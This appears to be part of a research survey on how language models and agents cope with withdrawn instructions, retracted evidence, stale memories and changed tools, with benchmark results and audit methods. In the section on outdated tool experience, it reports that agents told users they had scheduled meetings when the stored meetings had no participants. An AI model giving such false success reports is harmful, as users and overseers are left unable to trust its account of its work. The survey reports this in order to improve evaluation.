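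Two of the models kept most of their gains after being fine-tuned into assistants. A final stage of training on human preferences improved OLMo-2-7B's results but slightly worsened Llama-3.1-8B's, so an evaluator should test the finished assistant as well as the base model. Models originally trained on more text relative to their size tended to gain less, so it is risky to assume that larger commercial models would respond the same way.

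Continued training can work well for adding new facts. *PASTA* (2026) used paraphrases and text the model generated to raise accuracy on unfamiliar facts from 2% to as much as 82%. These facts did not replace older ones, so the result is little evidence of how well continued training corrects outdated answers.

Zhao and Zhu tested replacement by changing the order of the training text. They trained Gemma-2-9B on a shuffled set of dated historical records along with recent records arranged chronologically for each person. Its accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. In later updates that replaced old answers, the trained model needed 1.3 times fewer training steps than the original model. A model trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many steps as the one trained in order, so training in random order made later updates slower than no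 extra training did. Order can therefore supply some of the information about time that the loss lacks. But ordinary web pages don't arrive sorted by person and date, and sorting them would be much harder than sorting these records.

### Recall and dependent facts

Of these benchmarks, only *WikiBigEdit* asks questions that require combining facts. The others mainly test whether a model can recall a fact or predict text that contains it:

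| Test | Separates changed facts from new ones | Scores the old answer | Tests dependent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKL | Yes | No | No |
| TemporalWiki | No | No | No |
| EvolvingQA | Yes | Yes | No |
| WikiBigEdit | No | No | Partly |
| TiC-LM | No | No | No |
| Daily Oracle | No | No | No |

WikiBigEdit's questions that combine two facts test only part of propagation, because both facts come from the updates. For example, one question combines the fact that the podcast was named after the iPod with the fact that Apple makes the iPod. After a change of pope, a model also has to combine the new fact with something it may have learned years earlier, such as where the new pope was born. Researchers could test this by pairing each changed fact with a connected fact that the model already knew.

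*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts one at a time, checks whether the earlier ones remain usable, and compares the results with the original model given the relevant fact in its prompt. An evaluator could use the same comparison to interpret an updated model's answers. If the original model can name the new pope's birthplace when the prompt says who the pope is, but the updated model can't, the evaluator can ask the updated model who the pope is and, in a separate question that names him, where he was born. Correct answers to both would suggest that the model didn't connect the new fact to what it already knew, while a wrong birthplace would suggest that training damaged its knowledge of that fact.

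## Withdrawn instructions and retracted evidence within a conversation

An instruction that a user has withdrawn exists only in the context, unlike a developer's retired rule. The message that withdrew it is also in the context, and the model has to work out from both which instructions still apply. A model relapses when it still follows an instruction after the user has withdrawn it.

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to include an empty function called `sanitize_args` in every solution, and later tells it to stop. The model has relapsed if its next solution defines the function, but not if it only mentions the function's removal in a comment. The opposite error is forgetting, where the model stops following an instruction the user never withdrew, such as a request for code that needs only Python's standard library.

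An evaluator needs separate scores for forgetting instructions that are still in force and for obeying instructions that have been withdrawn. A model could avoid the first error by obeying every instruction forever, or the second by ignoring them all. The two scores can also move independently. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on conversations in which users add, change and withdraw formatting rules. The model followed 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and 65% of those in force at the eighth, but its rate of obeying withdrawn rules stayed between 9% and 13%.

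Tests of whether a model drops withdrawn instructions can miss cases where it goes back to following them. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) ran 50-turn conversations and found that accuracy recovered each time a new rule replaced the old one, but it scored only the rules in force. If a user replaces "write in capitals" with "use at most 50 words", a short reply in capitals gets full marks even though it still follows the withdrawn rule.

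### How RELAPSE-Code works

Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, built a test of relapse called RELAPSE-Code from 67 short Python tasks. For each task, three scoring programs check that the solution passes its unit tests, defines the required function and uses only the standard library. Zhu confirmed that all 201 of these programs accept a correct solution and reject deliberately faulty ones. Other scoring programs look for the extra functions that the user requests during the conversation.

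In one script, the user asks for a function that builds a palindrome, then requests five empty helper functions, including `audit_log` and `sanitize_args`, over five more messages. In another message, the user asks for a note on running time. In the last message, the user cancels `sanitize_args` and asks for lean code. The model then writes a single solution, which should contain the other four helpers. Nothing else in the task calls for `sanitize_args`, so if it appears, the cancelled request is almost certainly the reason.

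Each task has three versions. The delayed version puts unrelated messages between the requests and the withdrawal, the immediate version leaves those messages out, and the control has no withdrawal. The control tests whether the model adds the helpers when it should, because a model that never added them would appear to follow every withdrawal. The main test model, Qwen3-8B, met 98% of the requirements in force.

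The scripts contain no model replies before the final solution, so the model has never written the withdrawn helper itself. In a real conversation, it could copy its own earlier code, which might well make relapse more common.

Zhu also measures how much a single instruction influences the result:

effect = P(pass | full conversation) − P(pass | same conversation with the instruction blanked out)

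A solution passes if the instruction's own checker accepts it. The comparison prompt replaces the instruction with neutral text of the same length, so the rest of the prompt stays in the same position. If 98% of solutions define `audit_log` with the request in place and 1% do so without it, the effect is 0.97. A request to use only the standard library may have an effect near zero even if every solution complies, because the model would have done so anyway. A withdrawn request should have zero effect, and a clearly positive effect means that the old text still shapes the code.

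The procedure compares 3 to 30 pairs of solutions for each instruction and treats any estimate within 0.2 of zero as no effect, so it can miss a modest influence. Its estimates still predicted later relapse with an AUROC of 0.90.

### Relapse rises with the number of instructions

The table shows how often Qwen3-8B defined the withdrawn helper:

| Helpers requested | Immediate withdrawal | Delayed withdrawal |
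|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.238 |
| 8 | 0.304 | 0.403 |

Two stronger models didn't relapse in any delayed-withdrawal run (600 runs for Qwen3-Max and 594 for Kimi-K2.7-Code). With samples of that size, the true relapse rate could still be as high as about 0.5%.

The number of instructions may not itself cause the rise. When the user requests eight helpers and withdraws one, seven nearly identical functions remain, and a weak model may simply complete the list. Adding unrelated instructions instead of more helpers would separate the two explanations.

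The length of the conversation seems to matter less. Relapse was at 0.233 immediately after the withdrawal, and Zhu detected no change over the next eight turns. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *ComplexIF* for instructions still in force. Models did worse when they had to satisfy more instructions at once, but ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones.

Comments in the code don't reliably show whether a model has relapsed. In one solution, the model defined `helper_check` beside the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". Annotators who checked 182 solutions by hand, without knowing the program's results, initially missed four such functions that the program had detected.

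### Compiled lists and reminders

A product can avoid relapse by recording the user's instructions and sending the model a list of those still in force instead of the conversation. Zhu found no relapse in 2,968 solutions produced this way. This result is less surprising given that the prompt no longer contains the name of the withdrawn helper. The model does not have to interpret a withdrawal when it receives the list, so the result is not evidence that it could interpret one.

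The method used about 1.5 times as many tokens per delivered task. Between 7 and 11% of the solutions weren't readable as code, and Zhu left these out of the count. The scripts made every withdrawal explicit, whereas real users write things like "actually, never mind that", and the software would have to work out what "that" refers to. If the product saves its notes for later sessions, a mistake there could outlast the conversation.

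A one-sentence reminder is cheaper but only partly effective:

| Added to the conversation | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.135 |
| An irrelevant note about document numbering | 0.140 |
| A reminder that the user revoked the request | 0.087 |
| A reminder to define no helpers beyond those still needed | 0.047 |
| Compiled list instead of the conversation | 0 |

The irrelevant note, which served as a placebo, didn't help, so the drop from 0.135 to 0.087 probably comes from the reminder's information about the withdrawal and not from having extra text at the end. But the evidence for that drop is borderline, because one of Zhu's significance tests gave p = 0.083 after correction for multiple comparisons.

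Naming a withdrawn rule can also increase relapse. When Varshney and Yadav gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of the current rules, plus the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading, relapse rose from 0.130 to 0.380. It was 0.148 when they listed only the current rules. The model and the tasks both differ from Zhu's, so it is hard to know which difference matters. Evaluators should test the exact wording a product uses.

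### Stating the rules without obeying them

Varshney and Yadav wanted a model that keeps track of the rules itself. Their conversations last four to eight turns and use rules that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or ending with a set phrase. They count relapse only for rules that ordinary replies satisfy at most 10% of the time. For example, about 94% of ordinary replies don't contain the word "very", so its absence doesn't show that the model is still obeying a ban on it.

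Llama-3.1-8B first learned to write out the current and withdrawn rules before each reply. It then generated its own conversations and was trained further on the turns where the list was exactly right and the reply followed every current rule without relapsing into a withdrawn one. In the table of results, "familiar" rules are of kinds used in training, and the mixed set adds six new kinds.

| Version of the model | Rules stated exactly, familiar | Relapse, familiar | Relapse, mixed |
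|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| Self-improved | 92% | 0.258 | 0.246 |
| With preference training | 89% | 0.042 | 0.094 |

The self-improved model stated the rules correctly in 92% of turns with familiar rules, but it followed withdrawn rules more than twice as often as before. On the mixed set, it stated the rules correctly only about half the time. Varshney and Yadav attribute the relapses to their filter, which removed such cases from the training examples, so the model was never trained on one marked as wrong.

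Preference training supplied that signal. It used 931 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same conversation, and most pairs contrasted a relapse with a correct reply. When the researchers swapped half the labels, the training had no effect. When the pairs showed only violations of current rules, relapse rose to 0.284, so practice at obeying rules seems to make withdrawn ones harder to drop. The improved model scored 66.0% on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, down from 72.5% for the original.

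An evaluator who only asked the self-improved model to recite the rules would have missed its relapses. Larger models can also break rules they recite correctly, even when those rules are still in force. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, had seven models draft research plans under fixed constraints, then pressed them to make the plans more novel and ambitious. The models restated the constraints with 97% accuracy when asked. But GPT-5.4 restated the constraints correctly without fully following them in 8% of runs, and Llama-3.3-70B did so in 93%.

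Those rates came from Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, every model's rate was higher, and GPT-5.4's own rose to 42%. In most of the failures Opus found, the plan had stretched a constraint rather than broken it outright.

A model can easily recite rules that are still in the context by copying them, but asking it to list the current rules helps diagnose errors. If it lists a withdrawn rule as current, it has lost track of the change. If it lists the rules correctly but then follows the withdrawn one again, it is failing to apply what it can state. Kruthof asked in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question would not remind the model of the rules before its next reply.

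### Old values that stay readable

Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked inside eight models to see what happens to information that a user has replaced. They used booking conversations, in which a user might ask for a hotel in the north and later change this to the centre. The model then has to write a database search for the centre.

Given the two candidate values, probes on the activations at each mention identified the old value correctly 87 to 90% of the time and the new one 89 to 94%. The activations at each token depend only on the tokens up to that point, so nothing the user writes later can remove the old value from the activations at "north".

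The model therefore has to select the current value when it acts. Just before the search, probes picked the current value only 48 to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger models often chose correctly on the same examples, so they may hold the information in a form that the probes can't read.

To find out whether the old mention still influences the search, Dokme and Heck masked it, which means that they stopped later tokens from drawing on it. They measured the model's relative support for the first value:

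support = log P(first value) − log P(second value)

The experiment used 214 pairs of conversations for each model. The conversations in a pair differed only in a closing cue, which determined whether the first value was still current. Masking the mention of that value lowered the model's support for it by an average of 14.66 when it was current and 6.31 when the user had replaced it. A fall of 6.31 cuts the odds of the old value about 550-fold. Masking random text of the same length had almost no effect.

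The shift after replacement doesn't by itself show a fault. As Dokme and Heck acknowledge, hiding the only mention of "north" makes the word less likely even in a model that had correctly rejected it. Errors that arose naturally, where the model searched with the old value after it had been replaced, are better evidence. Masking the old mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors by Qwen-7B (61%) and 47 of 121 by Llama-8B (39%), while masking other text corrected 7 to 11%. The old mention therefore caused a good share of these errors, though most of Llama-8B's persisted without it.

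Right after the update, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models depended equally on both, and the other four depended more on the old one. Evaluators should therefore check an update again several turns later, even though Zhu found no such trend for withdrawn helpers.

### When the evidence goes but the answer stands

Users also retract evidence they gave earlier. The model should then drop the conclusions that depended on it and keep those that other evidence still supports. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether ten open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters do both.

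In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. For example, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model answers "B". The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The correct answer is still B, who has the highest score. In the other version, someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

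The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal. FOLIO and ProofWriter are sets of logic problems, and bAbI tests whether a model can track a changing situation.

| Task | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| FOLIO | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
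| bAbI | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |

Questions whose answers should stay the same were harder in every task except bAbI. The models answered every priority question correctly before the withdrawal, so the 46.7% reflects the effect of the withdrawal. On the logic problems, they got only 53 to 63% right before the retraction, so their low scores there are partly unrelated to it.

This is probably because models treat the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against B. In some of the written reasoning, models left out the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the others. This shortcut gives the right answer when the answer should change, because the top scorer is then one of the others, but the wrong answer when it should stay the same. The 93.1% is therefore weak evidence that models reconsidered what was left, and a test containing only cases where the answer should change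 would reward models for abandoning conclusions too readily.

Asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on answers that should not change by an average of only 3 points, compared with 1 point for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on each task raised it by 32 to 53 points. But a model fine-tuned on the priority task improved by only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, so it may have learned the task's format more than a general way to revise conclusions.

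### From small models to frontier ones

Most of the detailed evidence on relapse comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and some of it clearly doesn't apply to stronger models. Zhu's stronger models never defined the withdrawn helper. In *Lost with a Map*, models had to pick the current value in both members of a matched pair, and accuracy rose from 3% for Qwen-7B to 72% for Llama-70B. But larger models don't always score higher. On the priority questions where the answer should stay the same, Llama-3.1-8B scored 91% and Qwen3-14B scored 17%.

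A model that makes no errors on an easy test can still fail a harder one. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates to the same items and asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of replaced values grew, and telling the models to ignore earlier input helped little. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated this with 39 models, including GPT-5. Average accuracy fell from 94% with 3 values per item to 3% with 300, and 56% of the errors were earlier values of the same item.

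Model size explained only 6% of the variation between the models. Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the latest values almost as well as the first ones, so not every model has this weakness. The hardest setting involves nearly 14,000 updates, far more than any ordinary conversation.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, used more realistic tasks, such as coding, mathematics and database queries. Their simulated users replaced some details and withdrew others before asking for the result. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it got the final request in one message, but 18% after a conversation with many changes. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%, and six other models had similar drops.

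Conversation length alone doesn't explain the lower scores. When the user gave the final request at the start and then only confirmed it for the same number of turns, the average score was 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message and well above the 0.47 for conversations in which the request changed. For Qwen3.5-122B, adding a correct statement of the final request to a conversation with changes raised the score from 0.37 to 0.55, still far below the single-message average of 0.78. A compiled list may therefore help less when the old conversation stays in the prompt.

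These failures include more than relapse. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, but a model can also fail by forgetting a current requirement or making an ordinary mistake. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It tested five newer models as web agents whose users revise their goals partway through. The agents completed 28 to 43% of the tasks and responded appropriately to 67 to 69% of the revisions. On shorter tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied fewer requirements when users replaced a goal than when they added one, but the reverse was true on longer tasks.

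Frontier models thus still lose accuracy when users change their minds, but it is unknown how much of the loss is relapse. To measure relapse, an evaluator could use Zhu's checkers in longer conversations that include the model's own earlier solutions, and add instructions until even a strong model sometimes fails. The evaluator would then need the control without a withdrawal, because a model overloaded with instructions may leave out the helper only because it lost track of the original request.

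## Outdated memories and documents in assistants and agents

Withdrawn instructions usually disappear when a conversation ends, but saved memories and documents last much longer. Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, also store records of their past work. A search can bring an old note back into the prompt long after the facts have changed.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they enjoy cycling to work every day. Months later, the user mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. If the user then asks for a commute plan, the assistant can fail at three points. Retrieval fails if the search returns the note about cycling but not the one about the leg. Selection fails if the model sees both notes and still assumes the user can cycle. Action fails if the model plans a bike route even though it would answer correctly if asked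 whether the user can cycle.

A good plan normally requires all three steps to succeed:

success = P(new note retrieved) × P(treated as current, if retrieved) × P(acted on, if treated as current)

If these probabilities are 90%, 70% and 60%, the assistant succeeds 38% of the time, and a perfect search would raise this only to 42%.

### Changes the user never announces

STALE contains 400 such scenarios, which language models wrote and experts reviewed. The new statement does not explicitly retract the old one, and both appear in a history of up to 150,000 tokens that is mostly about other things.

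In a direct conflict, both statements concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does for the commute. Each scenario comes with three queries:

- a plain question, such as whether the user still commutes by bike
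- a false premise, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an open request, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

A language model judged whether each reply showed awareness of the change, and it agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of replies that passed. LightMem is a memory system that stores and searches notes, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers for it in this test.

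| Model | Direct: plain question | Direct: false premise | Direct: open request | Propagated: plain question | Propagated: false premise | Propagated: open request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
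| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the systems Chao and colleagues compared, apart from their own. When asked plainly, it could usually work out that something had changed, but it rarely objected when a request assumed nothing had. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. For example, a sensible bike maintenance plan fails if it doesn't mention that the owner can no longer ride the bike, even though the bike still needs maintenance.

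Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one propagated conflict, a user who has settled into life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected answer is that the user has left Portland, but they could be on holiday.

A later study, *TRACE* (2026), reports much higher scores on the propagated conflicts. Its results are for a Gemini model on two groups of 64 scenarios. A baseline called Static scored 70 to 73% on plain questions, 64 to 78% on false premises and 77 to 83% on open requests. With TRACE, a method for keeping memories valid in teams of agents, all these scores were between 89 and 92%. But two other baselines averaged less than 10% with Gemini, so scores depend heavily on how memory is handled. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement since the original test comes from better models.

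### When the search finds the new note

Chao and colleagues also found that, for plain questions, LightMem's search returned the new statement 77.5% of the time, but 56.1% of the answers in those cases were wrong. LightMem failed on about 63 of every 100 plain questions, and in roughly 43 of those its search had returned the new statement. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed most of the failures.

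The search ranked the old statement first for 88% of the plain questions, probably because a question about cycling resembles a note about cycling more than a note about a leg. LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new statement. It found the old statement in 60.5% of cases then, but judged that only 3.3% of those statements needed updating.

In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the selection step with a task from MemoryAgentBench, a test of agents' memory. The model receives numbered statements and an instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. For instance, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The correct answer is then "Thomas Kyd", although Beaumarchais wrote the play.

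For each of 74 questions with such a conflict, the researchers built two prompts of four statements. One contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones, which kept the prompts about the same length. With the obsolete statement present, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where an answer became wrong, the model gave the obsolete value.

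The newest statement was always present, so failed retrieval can't explain these errors. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may explain part of the effect, because the obsolete values often match what the model learned in training, while the new ones contradict it. Reversing the order, so that Kyd comes first and Beaumarchais replaces him, would help separate familiarity from the influence of the obsolete statement. The obsolete statement was also the only alternative that looked like an answer, because the unrelated statements shared no content words with the question. A statement that names the director of a production of the play would be a harder control.

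It is also unclear whether context corrects changeable facts more easily than fixed ones. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) compares two earlier studies, DynamicQA and MuLan, that reached opposite conclusions.

More context made it harder for the model to select the right statement. In a separate test on 100 questions, Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32%. The search found the newest statement every time at both limits. On the questions with a conflict, it also found the obsolete statement at the lower limit, so the further loss of accuracy on those questions came from adding other statements.

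### The same top result, different answers

Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, ran a similar comparison with true updates, using 468 facts about people's teams, employers and offices that changed between 2010 and 2020. Two memory designs put the same statement first for every question. One had removed older versions of the fact, while the other left them among the remaining four results. The table shows how often two models then gave the current answer:

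| Model reading the results | Old versions removed | Old versions kept | Old versions kept, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98% | 33% | 98% |
| GLM-4.6 | 98% | 68% | 96% |

Without dates, the models couldn't reliably identify the current statement, so many of these errors come from missing information and not from a preference for old facts. Once the years were added, both models nearly always chose correctly, although their weights hadn't changed. Familiarity with the old answer therefore didn't prevent them from using a true update. In the Figaro experiment, by contrast, Qwen2.5-7B failed even though the prompt explained the numbering. The smaller model, the fictional updates or the use of numbers instead of years could each explain the difference.

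Judging a memory system by its search results alone can favour the wrong design. In Murshed's tests, sorting the closest matches by date put the current fact first for 93% of questions, up from 46%. But when the results were shown without dates, sorting lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 56% to 33%. When Murshed reversed the order in which the model saw the statements, sorting raised accuracy by 14 percentage points. Evaluators should measure how often a search returns an old version of a fact alongside the current one, and also test the model's answers.

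### Experience of a tool that has changed

An agent can also act on an outdated memory of how to do something. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a meeting by listing the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent receives a tool description with the new field name but still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting.

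The researchers built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Six models completed a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other. As a control, the models also did the second task without any earlier experience. The researchers tested each change in both directions, so the results can't be due to one version being harder.

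Complete documentation explained the current interface fully. Incomplete documentation gave only the permitted values, for example that priority runs from 1 to 4, without saying which end is highest. The table shows how often the stored result was correct:

| Documentation | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

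Experience helped agents while it stayed valid, but outdated experience was worse than none. Agents with experience mostly stopped checking the documentation, and at most 6% searched it before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. After a change, agents with more practice did worse, with success falling from 46% for those with one earlier task to 26% for those with ten.

Storing the experience as notes or reusable scripts, instead of leaving the whole conversation in the prompt, reduced the loss from 53 points to between 20 and 30. But most of the notes still recorded the old field or value. Xu and colleagues also tried adding different instructions to the new task:

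| Added to the task | Complete documentation | Incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 23% |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | – |
| "Read the documentation", in the system prompt | 29% | – |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 25% |
| "Check the stored result" | 91% | 69% |

The position of the instruction mattered greatly, as did the position of the date for the Vietnamese provinces. Reading the documentation helped only if it contained the answer. Checking the result worked in both cases but took more than twice as many model calls as the task needed with valid experience.

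These services are small and always accept an outdated request. If a service rejected unknown fields, the agent might notice that its request was outdated, but Xu and colleagues didn't test this. They cite another study in which four of five real services ignored an undeclared field, so silent failure isn't limited to the services they designed.

An evaluator has to inspect the stored meeting rather than rely on the agent's report. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent reporting success.

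The score also depends on how the earlier experience was produced. After a change, agents succeeded 88% of the time when the researchers had written the earlier task and included a step that checked the result, but only 46% of the time when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. Agents given the researchers' version copied the check along with the rest of the procedure, so a test that used such a history would hide most of the problem.

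### Keeping only the latest value

Keeping only the latest value of each fact works well for numbered statements like those in MemoryAgentBench. *TEPA* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for both this rule and its more elaborate method, compared with 58% for a memory that only adds entries. In *StateFuse* (2026), four designs, including the latest-value rule, each scored 97.5% on 282 conflict questions. Published systems have done much worse on this kind of task. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) lists scores of 18% for the memory product Mem0 and 7% for its competitor Zep.

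The rule assumes that the software can recognise two statements as versions of the same fact. Murshed tested this by shortening names in later statements, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". A system that matched full names put the current fact first for 97% of questions before the names were shortened, but for only 17% afterwards. Matching names by shared groups of letters raised the figure to 71%, and applying the same matching to the question raised it to 83%.

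The rule also can't handle propagated conflicts, in which a change to one fact makes another outdated. If a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, the message doesn't say how they now commute, so the note about cycling remains the latest one on that subject.

### Rewriting entries or marking them invalid

*Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ERASE, a method that revises stored facts whenever a new document arrives. ERASE finds the entries most similar to the document, and a language model labels each one as supported, unaffected or contradicted. It then marks contradicted entries as false from that date or rewrites them. For example, after an article on the death of Elizabeth II, it can rewrite an entry about Scotland's head of state to name Charles III.

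ERASE raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points over ordinary retrieval on news and on conversations that stated every change. It brought no clear gain when one change had to be inferred from another, such as when someone's new job means that Jane is no longer their coworker. The search often missed the entries that needed changing. ERASE relies on affected entries resembling the new document, and an old note about cycling may not resemble a message about a basketball injury.

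It also assumes the model makes good decisions. In Murshed's reimplementation, which can delete entries, GLM-4.6 made the edits well enough for 98% of final answers to be correct. Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people whom the new statement didn't mention, and the search no longer returned any version of 13% of the facts.

Rewriting memories can also erase correct answers about the past. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a baseline in which a language model rewrites memories in place. The baseline correctly answered only 42% of questions about earlier states, while every method that kept the old records scored at least 95%.

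Marking an entry invalid keeps the history, but the search has to use the mark. Graphiti, the software behind Zep, marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as invalid in Murshed's test, yet its default search did not use the marks. Putting valid entries first raised the accuracy of the final answers from 59% to 89%.

### Following a change to other memories

CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues built alongside STALE, also looks for memories that a change affects indirectly. When a new session arrives, it extracts possible updates and searches for old memories about the same area of the user's life and related areas. For instance, a change in health leads it to check memories about routines. A language model then decides whether to keep each old memory, replace it, mark it stale or mark the current state as unknown. The model that answers the user treats only active memories as current.

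CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's average STALE score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It passed 78% of the false-premise queries for direct conflicts and 75% for propagated ones, far more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it passed only 32% of the open requests for direct conflicts and 43% for propagated ones, fewer than Gemini. CUPMem seems to have largely solved the problem of selection, but much of the problem of action remains.

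CUPMem relies on a list of life areas that its developers wrote in advance, so it may miss changes that the list doesn't cover. It could also score well on STALE even if it marked too many memories as outdated, because every scenario contains a real change and the queries don't check whether unaffected memories remain usable.

PACMI instead follows recorded dependencies. Suppose an agent has stored that Hotel X has rooms on 10 January, concluded that the hotel suits the trip, and decided to book it. If the agent later learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI marks the first record as superseded, the conclusion as needing verification, and the decision as historical only. Unconnected memories stay active, even if they also concern hotels. PACMI then checks whether the user's question assumes a superseded fact.

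PACMI answered 99% of 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. The dependencies contributed less to this result than one would expect from the design. When PACMI did not pass changes along them, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 83%. Each case had only six old memories and the prompt had room for five, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. Dependencies might matter more in a larger memory.

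The researchers also supplied the dependencies, whereas a real agent would have to record them or infer them from its notes. Recording them at least preserves the reason for each conclusion. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source was worse than an empty memory, because the system could no longer correct the conclusion.

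Another approach is to check each answer before the user sees it, without changing the memory store. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026), a language model lists the assumptions behind a draft answer and labels each as valid, stale or unknown. This directly targets the action step, where suggesting a bike route, for example, assumes that the user can cycle. But the check depends on the model's judgment and on a list of changed memories, which will be incomplete if the search misses the message about the user's leg.

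The leg will heal, and the note about cycling may then be right again. A system that deleted the note can't recover it, while one that marked it stale needs a reason to remove the mark. STALE doesn't test this kind of reversal, because each scenario contains only one change. An evaluator could add a message in which the user mentions their first ride since the accident, then ask for a commute plan again.

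## Checking a deployed product over time

Besides saved memories, a company may add web search to its product and put a hidden prompt, which may include today's date, before the user's question. Some products also route questions between models, so a small model may answer one question and a larger model with a later training cutoff may answer the next. The company can change any of these parts without announcing it or changing the name users see.

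If a chatbot names the former finance minister on Monday and the current one on Tuesday, the company may have updated the model, rewritten the prompt or sent the second question to a different model. A web search may also have returned a newer page, or the answer may vary by chance. To tell these causes apart, a tester needs to repeat the question and record the conditions of each run.

### What to record

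| Setting | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Access | App, website or developer interface; free or paid plan |
| Model | Name and version shown; whether the product chooses the model |
| Time | Date, time and time zone; any date in the prompt |
| Search | On, off or automatic; whether a search ran; pages cited |
| Account | Signed in or not; memories, custom instructions, browsing history |
| Place and language | Country; language of the question |
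| Generation | Reasoning setting; temperature, if the tester can set it |
| Text | Exact question and complete answer |

States United's *AI and Elections*, a US test of voter questions, tested Google's AI both in a private browsing session and through an account with a history of election-sceptic browsing. Language can affect which sources a product uses. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, covered news from six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English, but nine of the ten most-cited websites were mainly in English.

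### Search on and off

To locate an error, the tester asks the same question with search on and with search off, several times each and always in a new conversation:

| Search off | Search on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated | Current | The search corrects a missing update or an older-answer default |
| Current | Outdated | The search returned an old page and the model followed it |
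| Outdated | Outdated | No search ran, it found only old pages, or the model ignored a new one |

In the last case, the tester reads the pages the product cited. If one gives the new answer, the model probably had it and failed to use it. If none does, the tester can paste a current page into the prompt and ask again.

Many apps don't let users turn search off. A developer interface usually does, but it may also leave out the app's hidden prompt, so a comparison between the two could differ in both search and prompt. It is better to run the test twice through the developer interface, once with search on and once with it off, then check separately whether the app behaves like the run with search on.

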